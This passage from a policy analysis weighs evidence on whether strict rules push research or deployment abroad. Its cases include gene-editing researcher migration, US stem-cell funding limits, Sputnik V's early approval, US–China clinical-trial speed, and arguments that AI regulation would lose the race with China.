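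The study covered about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering, published between 2002 and 2021 by more than 100,000 researchers, and used the institutions named on the papers to work out where each author was employed. If a scientist published from Tokyo and then from London, it counted a move from Japan to the United Kingdom. For 2005, it recorded twelve moves from Japan to the United Kingdom, ten in the opposite direction, and 737 researchers who stayed in the United Kingdom. About 27% of the employment records were moves across a border, so gene researchers already moved a lot for reasons unrelated to regulation.

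The strictness measure combines three published surveys of national rules into a single score for each of 39 countries. The scores run from −2.1 for the loosest country to 3.3 for the strictest, with an average of zero.

Their model treats every ordered pair of countries in every year as one observation. In simplified form, it is

moves from i to j = a + b × gap + c × after + d × (gap × after) + controls

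The gap is country j's strictness minus country i's, and "after" is 1 from 2012 onwards and 0 before. One extra point of strictness in the destination changes the number of moves by b before 2012 and by b + d from 2012 onwards. So d, the interaction term, measures how much the effect of strictness changed once CRISPR was available. The United States attracts scientists for many reasons besides its rules, but a reason that was equally strong before and after 2012 should not affect d.

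O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate d at −0.025 without controls and −0.034 after controlling for each country's wealth, patents, research spending and top universities. Giving each pair of countries its own baseline as well does not change the second estimate. Each extra point of strictness therefore goes with 0.034 fewer arrivals a year for each pair of countries than the earlier pattern would predict, or about one fewer scientist every 29 years.

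Small numbers like this add up across many countries and years. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany lost about 31 gene researchers between 2012 and 2019. They do not show the calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce if Germany is on average about 3 points stricter than the other 38 countries:

0.034 × 3 points × 38 countries × 8 years ≈ 31

That is about four people a year. The gap affects moves in both directions, so the same model implies that a similar number of scientists who would have moved to Germany did not.

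The estimate has a standard error of 0.017, so its 95% range runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate, and Germany's loss could be anywhere from one researcher to about sixty. Its interpretation also depends on the controls. With them, b is 0.038, though not distinguishable from zero, and b + d is 0.004, so strictness hardly predicted where scientists went after 2012. On this reading, strict countries lost a slight advantage they may have had before, and scientists did not come to prefer permissive countries. Without controls, b + d is −0.035 and scientists do appear to prefer permissive countries. Either way, the 31 is a difference from an earlier trend, not a count of people who left Germany to escape its rules.

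The strictness scores add to the uncertainty, because the surveys behind them date from 2014, 2016 and 2020. A country that tightened its rules in 2015 has the same score for 2005 as for 2019.

Permissive countries might also have become more attractive to scientists of every kind after 2012, for example because their universities were growing. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt checked this with a placebo test, repeating the analysis on researchers in mental health and eating disorders, whom gene-editing rules should not affect. They found no significant change in where those researchers moved; with controls, the estimate was −0.006. This supports the regulatory explanation, though not conclusively, since the margin of error on the placebo estimate just about reaches −0.034.

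They also looked at where commercial work takes place and found that, after 2012, each extra point of strictness was associated with about one fewer registered gene-therapy trial per country each year and about 180 fewer gene-editing patent applications. The association is statistically weak for trials but strong for patents. Scientists in strict countries may also have sought more co-authors abroad, but that effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

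Patents and trials therefore seem to respond to rules more than scientists' careers do. This makes sense, because a company can run a trial in another country without asking its staff to emigrate. But these results do not show that anything moved. If a strict country has fewer trials, the missing trials may have been run in another country or not run at all. A government trying to hold back B, the dangerous technology, would have succeeded only in the second case.

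### How a scandal in one country affects others

A permissive country can also affect its neighbours through public opinion. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, recalls that his death made most of the field disappear for at least a decade.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested whether such reactions cross borders in a survey of 1,075 Americans in July 2020. Everyone read a short description of gene editing. A control group read nothing more, while the others read an invented news story, modelled on the He Jiankui affair, about scientists who had deleted genes linked to breast and prostate cancer from a group of babies. The story was randomly set in the United States, Britain or China. Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 10. The table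 gives the average difference from the control group.

| Statement | US scandal | British scandal | Chinese scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government should fund gene-editing research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| US patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| US gene-editing research needs stricter regulation | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

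All three stories clearly reduced Americans' support for funding American research, even when the scandal was at a foreign laboratory. The Chinese story seems to have reduced support the most, but the differences between foreign and domestic scandals were small enough to be due to chance.

Twitter posts provide some evidence of the same reaction outside the survey. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt collected about 50,000 posts that mentioned CRISPR from the weeks around He's announcement. After the announcement, the posts became more negative and expressed more moral outrage, including in countries far from China. People who post about CRISPR are not typical voters, but they were reacting to a real event.

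The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that scandals tighten rules elsewhere, because none of the stories increased demand for regulation. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt suggest that people already wanted strict rules, which left little room for an increase. That may be right, but it does not explain why the British scandal reduced demand for stricter rules by about half a point among respondents who correctly recalled where the story took place.

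A scandal could still lead to tighter rules indirectly. Politicians who see support for a technology falling may cut its funding or restrict it, and scientists may ask for restrictions to win back public trust. If enough countries tightened their rules, those rules would become more alike and there would be less reason to move. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt suggest this possibility but do not test it, and they call the evidence of convergence since 2012 mixed.

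They also point out an opposing incentive. A country with loose rules keeps the researchers and investment it attracts, but the backlash from an accident there falls on every country that uses the technology. The country with loose rules therefore has too little reason to prevent accidents.

A scandal in South Korea led the government to tighten its research rules, which pushed work abroad, and some of the restrictions lasted little more than a decade. In 2004 Woo Suk Hwang, the country's most celebrated cloning researcher, told the New York Times that he would move abroad if the government banned his work. The government did not ban it then, but in late 2005 reports emerged that he had fabricated results and coerced women in his laboratory into donating eggs. The government tightened its rules, and four years passed before the national bioethics commission would consider approving research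 on human embryonic stem cells. Korean scientists did their embryo work in Los Angeles and Oregon instead, and one laboratory used embryos from fertility clinics in Iran. After heavy lobbying, Korea loosened its rules on gene-therapy research in 2019.

Backlash is a poor safeguard for the order of deployment because it starts only after somebody has used B. It can also hold back A, the protective technology. The Americans in the survey withdrew support from gene-editing research in general, including research on making editing safer.

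### American limits on stem-cell funding

The CRISPR study compares countries whose rules differ in many ways. American policy on embryonic stem cells provides a cleaner test, because the government changed one rule on a known date and the change surprised most scientists.

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying human embryos. A team led by James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing and share. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but a laboratory that also took federal money had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded work. The approved lines were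 a poor substitute for new ones because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how the policy affected American research. Science was growing quickly in other countries anyway, so a simple count of papers would have been misleading. They instead recorded which scientists cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, reasoning that almost any later work in the field would have to cite at least one. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, because that field began growing rapidly at about the same time and the policy did not affect it. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

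"Growing Stem Cells" (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below the expected level after President Bush announced limits on federal funding in August 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with foreign partners had lost less initially. Private donors probably helped, since universities such as Harvard started large fundraising campaigns soon after the announcement. State governments also funded the research, but New Jersey awarded the first state grants only in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

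In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) seemingly concluded the opposite, that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for RNA interference and slightly more than for other stem-cell research.

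Timing explains much of the disagreement. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged at first. But scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a large early shortfall barely affects a total for the whole period. A restriction like this one achieves almost nothing if A needs ten years to spread, but the early shortfall is what matters if A needs only two and laboratories elsewhere are not ready to take over. In 2001, Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain already had experienced groups.

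The overall figures also don't show a change in the work that the policy targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Moon and Cho found in a 2014 analysis, cited by Vakili and colleagues, that American scientists did relatively less of this work while scientists in countries with flexible rules did relatively more.

#### When the work moves but the scientists stay

Outright restrictions seem to have had a much larger effect than the funding limits. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, whose rules or culture constrained embryonic stem-cell research, in most cases by making it illegal. These countries contributed to 28% of papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but only 11% of papers on human embryonic ones. Countries with flexible rules contributed to 43% of papers on other stem cells and 54% of those on embryonic ones. Germany's share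 was 8% for other stem cells and 4% for embryonic ones.

Some of this difference may reflect national attitudes that would have kept scientists away even without a law. But if restrictions explain even part of it, they changed where research happened far more than the 31 departing German gene researchers would suggest. The fields and measures differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that studies of migration miss some of the shift, because research can move abroad without anyone changing jobs when scientists in permissive countries take up questions that others have had to leave alone. In interviews for a doctoral thesis, people in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had made it strategic for them to enter the wider field of regenerative medicine.

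Scientists can also move work abroad by collaborating. Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. American scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. A shared project lets the American partner contribute ideas and analysis while the foreign partner handles the cells that American funders will not pay for.

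Research also moved within the United States. From about 2007, publications rose steeply in the five states that had begun funding the field in 2005 and 2006, and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American publications, but it was already strong in biology, so its funding cannot explain all of that share. Still, a national policy that leaves states free to fund the same work will partly move that work between states instead of reducing it.

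Shares of publications cannot show whether the world did less of this research in total. If a restriction in Germany led a team in Singapore to do work that Germans would otherwise have done, it delayed research only in Germany. If the Singapore team would have done the same work anyway, the restriction reduced the total.

### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with weaker ones, a similar question with far more data. They call this movement the pollution haven effect. Many studies find that the average effect on foreign investment is small, often too small to distinguish from zero. The usual explanation is that complying with pollution rules costs a company little compared with what it gains from a large market, good suppliers and reliable institutions.

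Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, disagree, reporting robust evidence of a pollution haven effect in data on 111 countries from 2001 to 2018. Their measure separates the rules a government adopts from how well it enforces them, which may partly explain the different result. A strict law without inspectors costs a factory very little, so a study that counts only laws will classify some lax countries as strict. The American stem-cell clinics would cause the same error in such a study.

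Averages across all industries also hide differences between them. The effects tend to be clearer in heavily polluting industries, where compliance costs more. Strict rules at home seem to increase companies' purchases of existing businesses abroad more than their construction of new plants there, perhaps because buying is quicker. Strict rules may also attract some clean industries, which would partly offset the departure of other industries in national totals.

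Even if factories move, the damage may be limited. Pooled estimates of foreign investment's effect on a host country's emissions are close to zero, possibly because some foreign companies bring cleaner equipment.

Biotechnology companies may have a much stronger incentive to avoid rules than the average factory. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) compared the cost of developing gene-edited crops under the rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and the rules for conventional hybrids. Including the cost of delays, development was 63 to 76% more expensive under the stricter GMO rules. The yearly benefit needed to break even was about 2.5 to 2.8 times as high, and many minor crops could never earn that much.

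These figures measure the incentive to move, not how many companies have moved. Moving may also leave a company subject to some of the rules it wanted to avoid. A plant breeder who leaves Germany for the United States escapes German rules on laboratories and field trials, but still needs European approval to sell the crop in Europe.

### When a large market's rules spread outward

The breeder's problem shows how a strict country can influence work beyond its borders. If a market is too valuable to give up, companies everywhere have to meet its standards. Making a single version that satisfies the strictest regulator is often cheaper than making separate versions for the strict market and everyone else. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose car exhaust standards influenced cars sold elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European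 Union's version the Brussels effect.

Foreign governments may later adopt the same rules. Exporters who already comply lose nothing from a strict law at home, and may lobby for one so that local competitors face the same costs. A large market can also promote its rules directly. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What regulatory and diplomatic steps are necessary to forge a transatlantic alliance* (2022) claims that "aggressive diplomacy" by the European Union led many developing countries to copy its rules on genetically modified crops. The article is an opinion piece opposing those rules, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

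Whether rules spread in this way depends first on what they apply to. A company cannot avoid a rule about products by moving its laboratory, because the rule applies wherever the product was developed. But a German rule about how scientists may treat embryos in the laboratory applies only in Germany. The strict country also needs customers who will not go abroad to buy, and officials who can check what they buy. Making separate versions for different markets must also be expensive. Keeping grain varieties separate is expensive because farmers, traders and shippers easily mix them, so a country that exports grain to Europe has a reason to keep unapproved varieties out of its fields altogether.

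Embryo editing meets hardly any of these conditions. A clinic abroad does not need permission to sell in Europe, because European customers can travel to it, and nobody can inspect the product when they return pregnant. The outward force is weaker still against a government that wants B for itself. An intelligence service with a code-breaking computer has nothing to sell, so losing access to European customers would not deter it.

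Permissive rules can spread too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has approved a new framework for gene-edited plants. The institute, which supports lighter regulation, welcomes this as a move away from decades of excessive caution. If Europe accepts more of these plants, countries that kept them out of their fields to protect exports will have less reason to. An ordering that relies on one large market's caution therefore lasts only as long as that market stays cautious.

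### What an average leaves out

The two best-documented cases in reproductive medicine would probably not appear as relocations in data like O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's. He Jiankui worked in his own country, and journals rejected his paper. John Zhang kept his practice in New York and sent embryos to Mexico. Tracking scientists by the addresses on their publications is a good way to find ordinary career moves, but people who get around a rule to use a technology early may publish late or never, and may not change jobs.

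Besides the number of people who move, a government needs to know how likely each of them is to use B before A is ready. Suppose that 31 researchers relocate and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^31, or about 27%. Stopping half of them from leaving would reduce it to about 14%. But if each had only a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 3% even if all 31 left. None of these studies estimates that individual chance. It probably varies widely, since most scientists who move want a better laboratory and very few want to do something that their profession condemns.

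O'Brien-Udry and Pratt offer one hint about how researchers behave in permissive countries. In their data, countries with looser rules tended to have more retracted gene-editing papers (the correlation between strictness and the number of retractions was −0.39). But permissive countries such as the United States and China also publish a great deal, and the link between strictness and the proportion of papers retracted was weaker and could be due to chance. Journals also retract papers for honest errors, so a retraction is poor evidence of recklessness.

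A loss of about four researchers a year would hardly change how widely the world uses B. But the date of first deployment is a minimum, and an average isn't enough to determine it.

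## Competition between states: vaccines, biotechnology and AI

A government can use a technology early without moving anywhere, so its decision will not show up in data on migrating scientists or relocated trials. The race models suggest that rivalry will speed up that decision, but people who worry about such races tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a state deploys sooner than it otherwise would because a rival might be first. The second is that once one state has deployed, others speed up or lower their standards. The third is that politicians and companies use the fear of rivals, justified or not, to argue against rules.

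Any of these claims could be true without the others. Showing that rivalry hurried a state requires some idea of when it would have acted without rivals. Showing that other states followed requires a date or a standard that changed because of the first deployment. The claim about arguments is the easiest to establish, since speeches and submissions are public, but people can repeat an argument for years without changing any rules.

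### Russia registers a vaccine before its large trial

On 11 August 2020 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. Akst, in *Russia Approves World's First Coronavirus Vaccine*, describes this as a claim to have won a global race. The vaccine's name, Sputnik V, recalled the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which developed the vaccine, had started testing it in people only 55 days earlier.

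A Covid-19 vaccine is a protective technology, so nobody wanted it delayed, but Russia reversed the usual order of testing and approval. It registered Sputnik V before the vaccine's phase 3 trial had enrolled anyone. Regulators normally wait for the results of this trial, in which researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many fall ill.

The evidence at that point came from 76 volunteers in two trials, and Gamaleya had published none of it. According to Scientific American's *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*, the registration certificate listed antibodies in 38 participants and side effects such as fever and headache. Antibodies suggest that a vaccine works but do not prove that it prevents disease. Seventy-six people are also too few to reveal a rare harm. If a vaccine seriously injured one person in a thousand,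 a trial of that size would have about a 7% chance of including at least one case, compared with 95% for a trial of 3,000 people.

Some Russians objected too. Svetlana Zavidova, who headed an association of companies that run clinical trials, had asked the health ministry to postpone the registration. She wrote that registering the vaccine would not make Russia a leader in the race and would expose its citizens to unnecessary danger. Alexey Chumakov, a researcher in Moscow, guessed that the vaccine had about a 20% chance of making things worse. Both spoke to *Science*, and the Pulitzer Center carries its report as *Russia’s Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press* (2020).

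That report also found that the certificate was far more cautious than Putin's announcement. It allowed the vaccine only for a small number of people in vulnerable groups, such as medical staff and the elderly, and ruled out wide use before 1 January 2021. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that Russian ministers, by contrast, expected industrial production in September and perhaps mass vaccination in October.

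#### The later result

The vaccine worked well. *Safety and efficacy of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based heterologous prime-boost COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, February 2021) gives interim results from a trial that enrolled 21,977 adults in Moscow between September and November 2020. Three-quarters received the vaccine. From the day of the second dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 in the placebo group. That is an efficacy of 91.6%, with a margin of error from 85.6% to 95.2%. Serious medical problems were about equally common in both groups, and the researchers attributed none to the vaccine.

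*Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* mentions concerns about repeated patterns in the paper on Sputnik V's first 76 volunteers. Ten scientists wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, that the vaccine's efficacy in the later trial was suspiciously similar across age groups. The Russian Direct Investment Fund, which helped fund the trial, was also promoting the vaccine abroad. But *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* (Mikule, Reissaar and colleagues, 2021) cites records from Argentina and San Marino, covering more than 2.8 million doses, which also suggested that the vaccine was safe and effective.

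This result does not show that registering the vaccine in August was a good decision. If Chumakov's guess was right, the decision had a four in five chance of not making things worse, so a good outcome was likely even if the decision was reckless. The critics had objected that nobody yet knew whether the vaccine would fail, and had not predicted that it would.

#### How much earlier did Russia deploy?

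Russia registered its vaccine nearly four months before Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, but began mass vaccination on 18 January 2021, about a month after Britain and the United States did. Mikule and colleagues report that manufacturers made only two million two-dose kits in 2020, partly because the second dose was hard to produce. By the end of June 2021, 15.5% of Russians had received a first dose, compared with 66% of people in Britain and 54% in the United States.

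Low demand was an obstacle as well as production, and Moscow had more doses than people willing to take them. In surveys in both February and April, 62% of Russians did not want Sputnik V. Mikule and colleagues suspect that the rushed approval partly caused this reluctance, though Russians were already unusually wary of vaccines. If they are right, Russia's attempt to be first made people less willing to be vaccinated and so delayed the protection that early approval was supposed to bring.

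In practice, Russia mostly kept the usual order. Selected groups received early doses, but mass vaccination began only after the phase 3 trial had produced interim results. The race affected the timing of the announcement much more than that of widespread use.

Rivalry was probably one reason for the early announcement, given how Putin presented it. A second announcement fits this pattern. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes that Russia announced 92% efficacy in November 2020, two days after Pfizer and BioNTech reported a figure above 90%.

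But Russia had other reasons to hurry, starting with the pandemic. China relaxed the usual order too, authorising a vaccine for emergency use while its phase 3 trial was still running, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*. Russia could also make money by selling its vaccine abroad. On the day the vaccine was registered, the head of the investment fund said that 20 countries had asked for a billion doses, and by May 2021 more people had received a first dose abroad than in Russia. A Russian law also stops the government from buying a foreign product once two Russian equivalents exist, and Mikule and colleagues suggest that quick approvals may have been a way to keep imports out.

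Sputnik V therefore gives modest support to the claim that rivalry makes a state deploy early. It is good evidence that a government wanted to be seen to be first, but weaker evidence that many people received the vaccine sooner as a result.

### How other regulators responded

Two months after Russia's registration, the FDA published a rule that made a quick American approval almost impossible. The agency wanted vaccine makers to apply for emergency authorisation only after at least half of the participants in their large trials had been followed for two months or more after their last dose.

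The White House had blocked the FDA's coronavirus vaccine rule, and an official claimed there was "no clinical or medical reason" for it. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* reports that the FDA posted the rule anyway on 6 October 2020. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) quotes Donald Trump's response on Twitter: "just another political hit job!"

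Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, had a medical reason for requiring a median of two months of follow-up. He explains in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) that the most worrying complications, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within six weeks to two months. The FDA also prefers to have safety data on at least 3,000 people, which the requirement made very likely in trials this large. Marks described the requirement as a compromise between speed and caution.

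This is evidence against the claim that one early deployment makes others follow, but it is an imperfect test because the FDA was resisting a domestic deadline. Trump complained that the rule would delay a vaccine until after the election on 3 November, not that Russia was ahead. The FDA's decision shows that a regulator with a strong reputation can refuse to hurry even when the president objects, but not how it would have responded to serious pressure to match Russia.

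The companies did not want to fight the rule either. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, could not imagine a company challenging it, because vaccine makers relied on the agency to vouch for their products. Vaccines are unusual in needing public trust. A vaccine is useless to a government if people refuse to take it, whereas a code-breaking computer works whether or not the public trusts it.

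#### Eight days in Europe

By mid-December 2020, Britain and the United States were vaccinating people with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine while the EU was still waiting for the European Medicines Agency to approve it. The Standard's *EU regulators move up Pfizer vaccine evaluation* reports that some Europeans were particularly annoyed because BioNTech is a German company. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had said that leaving the EU made Britain more able to act, according to The National's *European Medicines Agency faces pressure to approve EU Covid-19 vaccine*. Poland and then Germany pressed the agency to move faster.

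The EMA brought its decisive meeting forward from 29 to 21 December, which DW attributed partly to political pressure. According to *EU regulators move up Pfizer vaccine assessment to Dec. 21* (Grieshaber and Jordans, 2020), the agency said it had received more data from the companies. PMLiVE reports that the agency also said it would finish its assessment only when the data were robust and complete enough to weigh the vaccine's benefits against its risks. Both explanations may be true. Even if the new data made no difference, the visible effect of other countries' early use was to bring the meeting forward by eight days, and the EMA announced no change in its standard of evidence.

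Some governments relaxed their procedures to get Sputnik V. Hungary and Slovakia each ordered two million doses without waiting for a decision from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Slovakia's drug agency then complained that the doses it received differed from those that outside scientists had reviewed, and the government approved the vaccine only after a laboratory in Hungary retested the doses. Brazil's regulator first rejected the vaccine because samples appeared to contain viruses able to reproduce. It later allowed use in six states, for no more than 1% of the population and with close monitoring.

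These countries were importing a protective product in an emergency rather than rushing out their own to keep up with Russia. Their decisions are better evidence that a permissive regulator can weaken stricter procedures elsewhere by offering something people want.

### The competition to start clinical trials

The United States and China also compete over how quickly a new drug reaches its first human volunteers. A company needs permission before it tests a new drug in people. In the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. If the application succeeds, the company can begin a phase 1 trial, which mainly checks safety in a small group.

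China has been shortening its reviews of proposed drug trials for years. Since 2019, a trial has been able to go ahead if the drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), doesn't object within 60 working days. According to the regulator's account in China Daily (2025), reviews had already fallen to an average of about 50 working days when it added a 30-working-day route for certain innovative drugs. That route is about four weeks faster than the average review.

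China was already preparing the 30-day route before reports appeared of possible American sanctions on Chinese drugmakers, so the reports can't have caused the policy, though they may have affected the day of the announcement. Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025) described a draft in early July, which followed a pilot programme from July 2024. The timing still made the change look like a move against the United States. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, notes that the reports sent Hong Kong's biotech index down 7% on 11 September 2025. The NMPA announced the route less than 48 hours later.

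The regulator gave ordinary industrial reasons for the faster review, such as helping Chinese research fit into global drug development. According to NMPA (2025), it also wanted companies to consult earlier with the doctors running a trial, so that speed would not weaken risk control. These official explanations may be incomplete. They are consistent with a country that wants a larger drug industry, whether or not it has a particular rival in mind.

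Another change in 2026 concerned urgently needed drugs already sold in other countries. NMPA (2026) promises to cut ten working days from laboratory testing of some of these drugs, and in some cases a company can skip a clinical trial in China. China is following earlier deployments elsewhere, but this has little in common with a race, because China is using the evidence from those deployments. The benefit of letting countries move at different speeds is that later ones can use this evidence.

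#### The American response

American officials reacted openly to China. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, noted that China had started four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). China also has about four times as many people, so the two countries start roughly the same number of trials per person. The total still matters because drug companies choose among countries, and the United States had long been the main place to develop new drugs.

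In June the Department of Health and Human Services announced a set of reforms called Operation TrialBlazer. Fierce Biotech reported that officials wanted to speed up phase 1 trials and draw companies back from faster countries such as China and Australia. BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials* quotes a complaint by Kennedy, the health secretary, that the American system "drives too much clinical research overseas".

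The government's case rests on comparisons like these:

| Stage | United States | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the meeting before an IND to its approval | Up to 380 days | About 220 days | No comparable figure |
| Early development through phase 1 | Up to two years | About nine months | No comparable figure |
| From final trial plan to first trial activity | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Under 70 days |

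The figures in the top row come from Makary, in RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly*. The phase 1 figures come from Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026), and the Australian figure comes from HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*. Both comparisons with China compare an American maximum with a Chinese figure that appears to be typical, so they probably exaggerate the difference, though the American process may well be slower on average too.

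The reforms mainly concern the work a company does before it files an application. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside research institutions would help companies prepare their applications and submit them in stages. The FDA also opened a contact centre for questions about early trials and clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a first trial. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* reports the FDA's finding that some companies had been sending more data than necessary, and removing that work saves time without lowering any standard.

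The pilot is harder to judge because it has barely begun. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the agency would choose outside institutions as reviewers by the end of the year and take the first applications in 2027. It is unclear whether these institutions will examine risks as carefully as FDA staff, especially if companies pay them.

#### What the two countries are racing for

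This is the clearest case of a state changing its rules because another moved faster. American officials cited China's speed and announced reforms in response. The reforms shorten an early part of the invention-deployment gap by making it quicker to get permission to begin testing, but the last step, approval for sale, still requires evidence as strong as before.

Rivalry with China is only part of the explanation. American officials also wanted to attract trials from Australia, an ally. Cooley notes that in 2010 more than half of trial sites were already outside the United States, and that 80% of applications to sell a drug in the United States included foreign data. The government worried about companies leaving for faster regulators long before it worried about China. Much of what officials call a race with China is therefore the competition for firms that regulatory arbitrage tends to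 produce.

If the FDA matched China's speed, the world's first trial of a new drug might not start much sooner. A company willing to go abroad can already begin in Australia within about ten weeks of finishing its plan, so a faster FDA would mostly change where that company runs its trial. This could improve oversight, since Applied Clinical Trials reports that the agency is concerned about losing influence over trials that move offshore. But a company that would have stayed in the United States anyway would start sooner.

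How regulatory delay affects a planned order of deployment depends on what regulators do with the time. If a company spends the wait preparing unnecessary paperwork, protective technologies get a few extra months to spread, but only by accident. A government that wanted to hold back one dangerous treatment could do so more efficiently with a rule about that treatment than by keeping every trial slow.

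### Fear of rivals as an argument against AI rules

Statements about rivalry are much more common in AI policy than in drug regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. On this view, moving a month faster does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would, so governments should win first and write the rules later.

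Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, questions whether abandoning rules would help a country win anything worth having in the AI race, though he does not dispute that the race exists. He finds that the argument for abandoning them is widely used in Washington. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz urged the United States to out-innovate China and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safeguards, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership.

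The largest AI companies made similar arguments in March 2025, when the government asked for advice on its AI plan:

| Company | What it warned of | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the US by 2030 | A voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a patchwork of state rules |
| Google | A global competition that policy decisions would settle | Federal law that overrides state rules on the most advanced models |
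| Anthropic | Powerful Chinese systems, and American developers forced overseas by a lack of energy | Fewer procedural barriers to deployment, but also government capacity to test powerful systems |

The request for submissions invited the companies to write about competition with China, because the president had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A submission that ignored China would have missed the point. Anthropic also asked for government testing, which fits poorly with the idea that it simply wanted less oversight. The submissions are evidence of what the companies asked for in early 2025, not of what they have believed since.

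Abiri also attributes the argument's success to the interests it serves, since companies prefer freedom and politicians prefer simple stories. That is plausible, but companies may also believe the argument, and the fear behind it could be justified regardless of who benefits.

#### Did the argument change any rules?

The argument that regulating AI would make the United States lose the race to China has had mixed success. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI used it, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. Trump did reverse Biden's order on AI, though he might have done so without this argument.

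China seems to have made a similar trade on a smaller scale. Its leaders describe AI as a strategic contest, and in July 2023 the government softened its draft rules for generative AI. It dropped a general requirement for licences before release and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of political content. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. It might have made the same changes for purely commercial reasons, to build a larger AI industry.

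There is clear evidence that people use fear of rivals to argue against rules, but weaker evidence that this fear determines what the rules are. Many countries may have weak AI laws simply because the technology is new.

#### Is the fear justified?

Abiri argues that giving up rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules substantially slow developers down, and being first makes a country safer.

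The American lead over China in AI has narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion in private investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs, and the cost of using a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years.

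The tests may account for some of this convergence. When every good model gets nearly all the questions right, their scores have to be close, even if one would be much better at harder work. The figures are also from early 2025, which makes them old by the standards of AI. They still show that a large advantage in money and hardware did not by itself keep rivals far behind.

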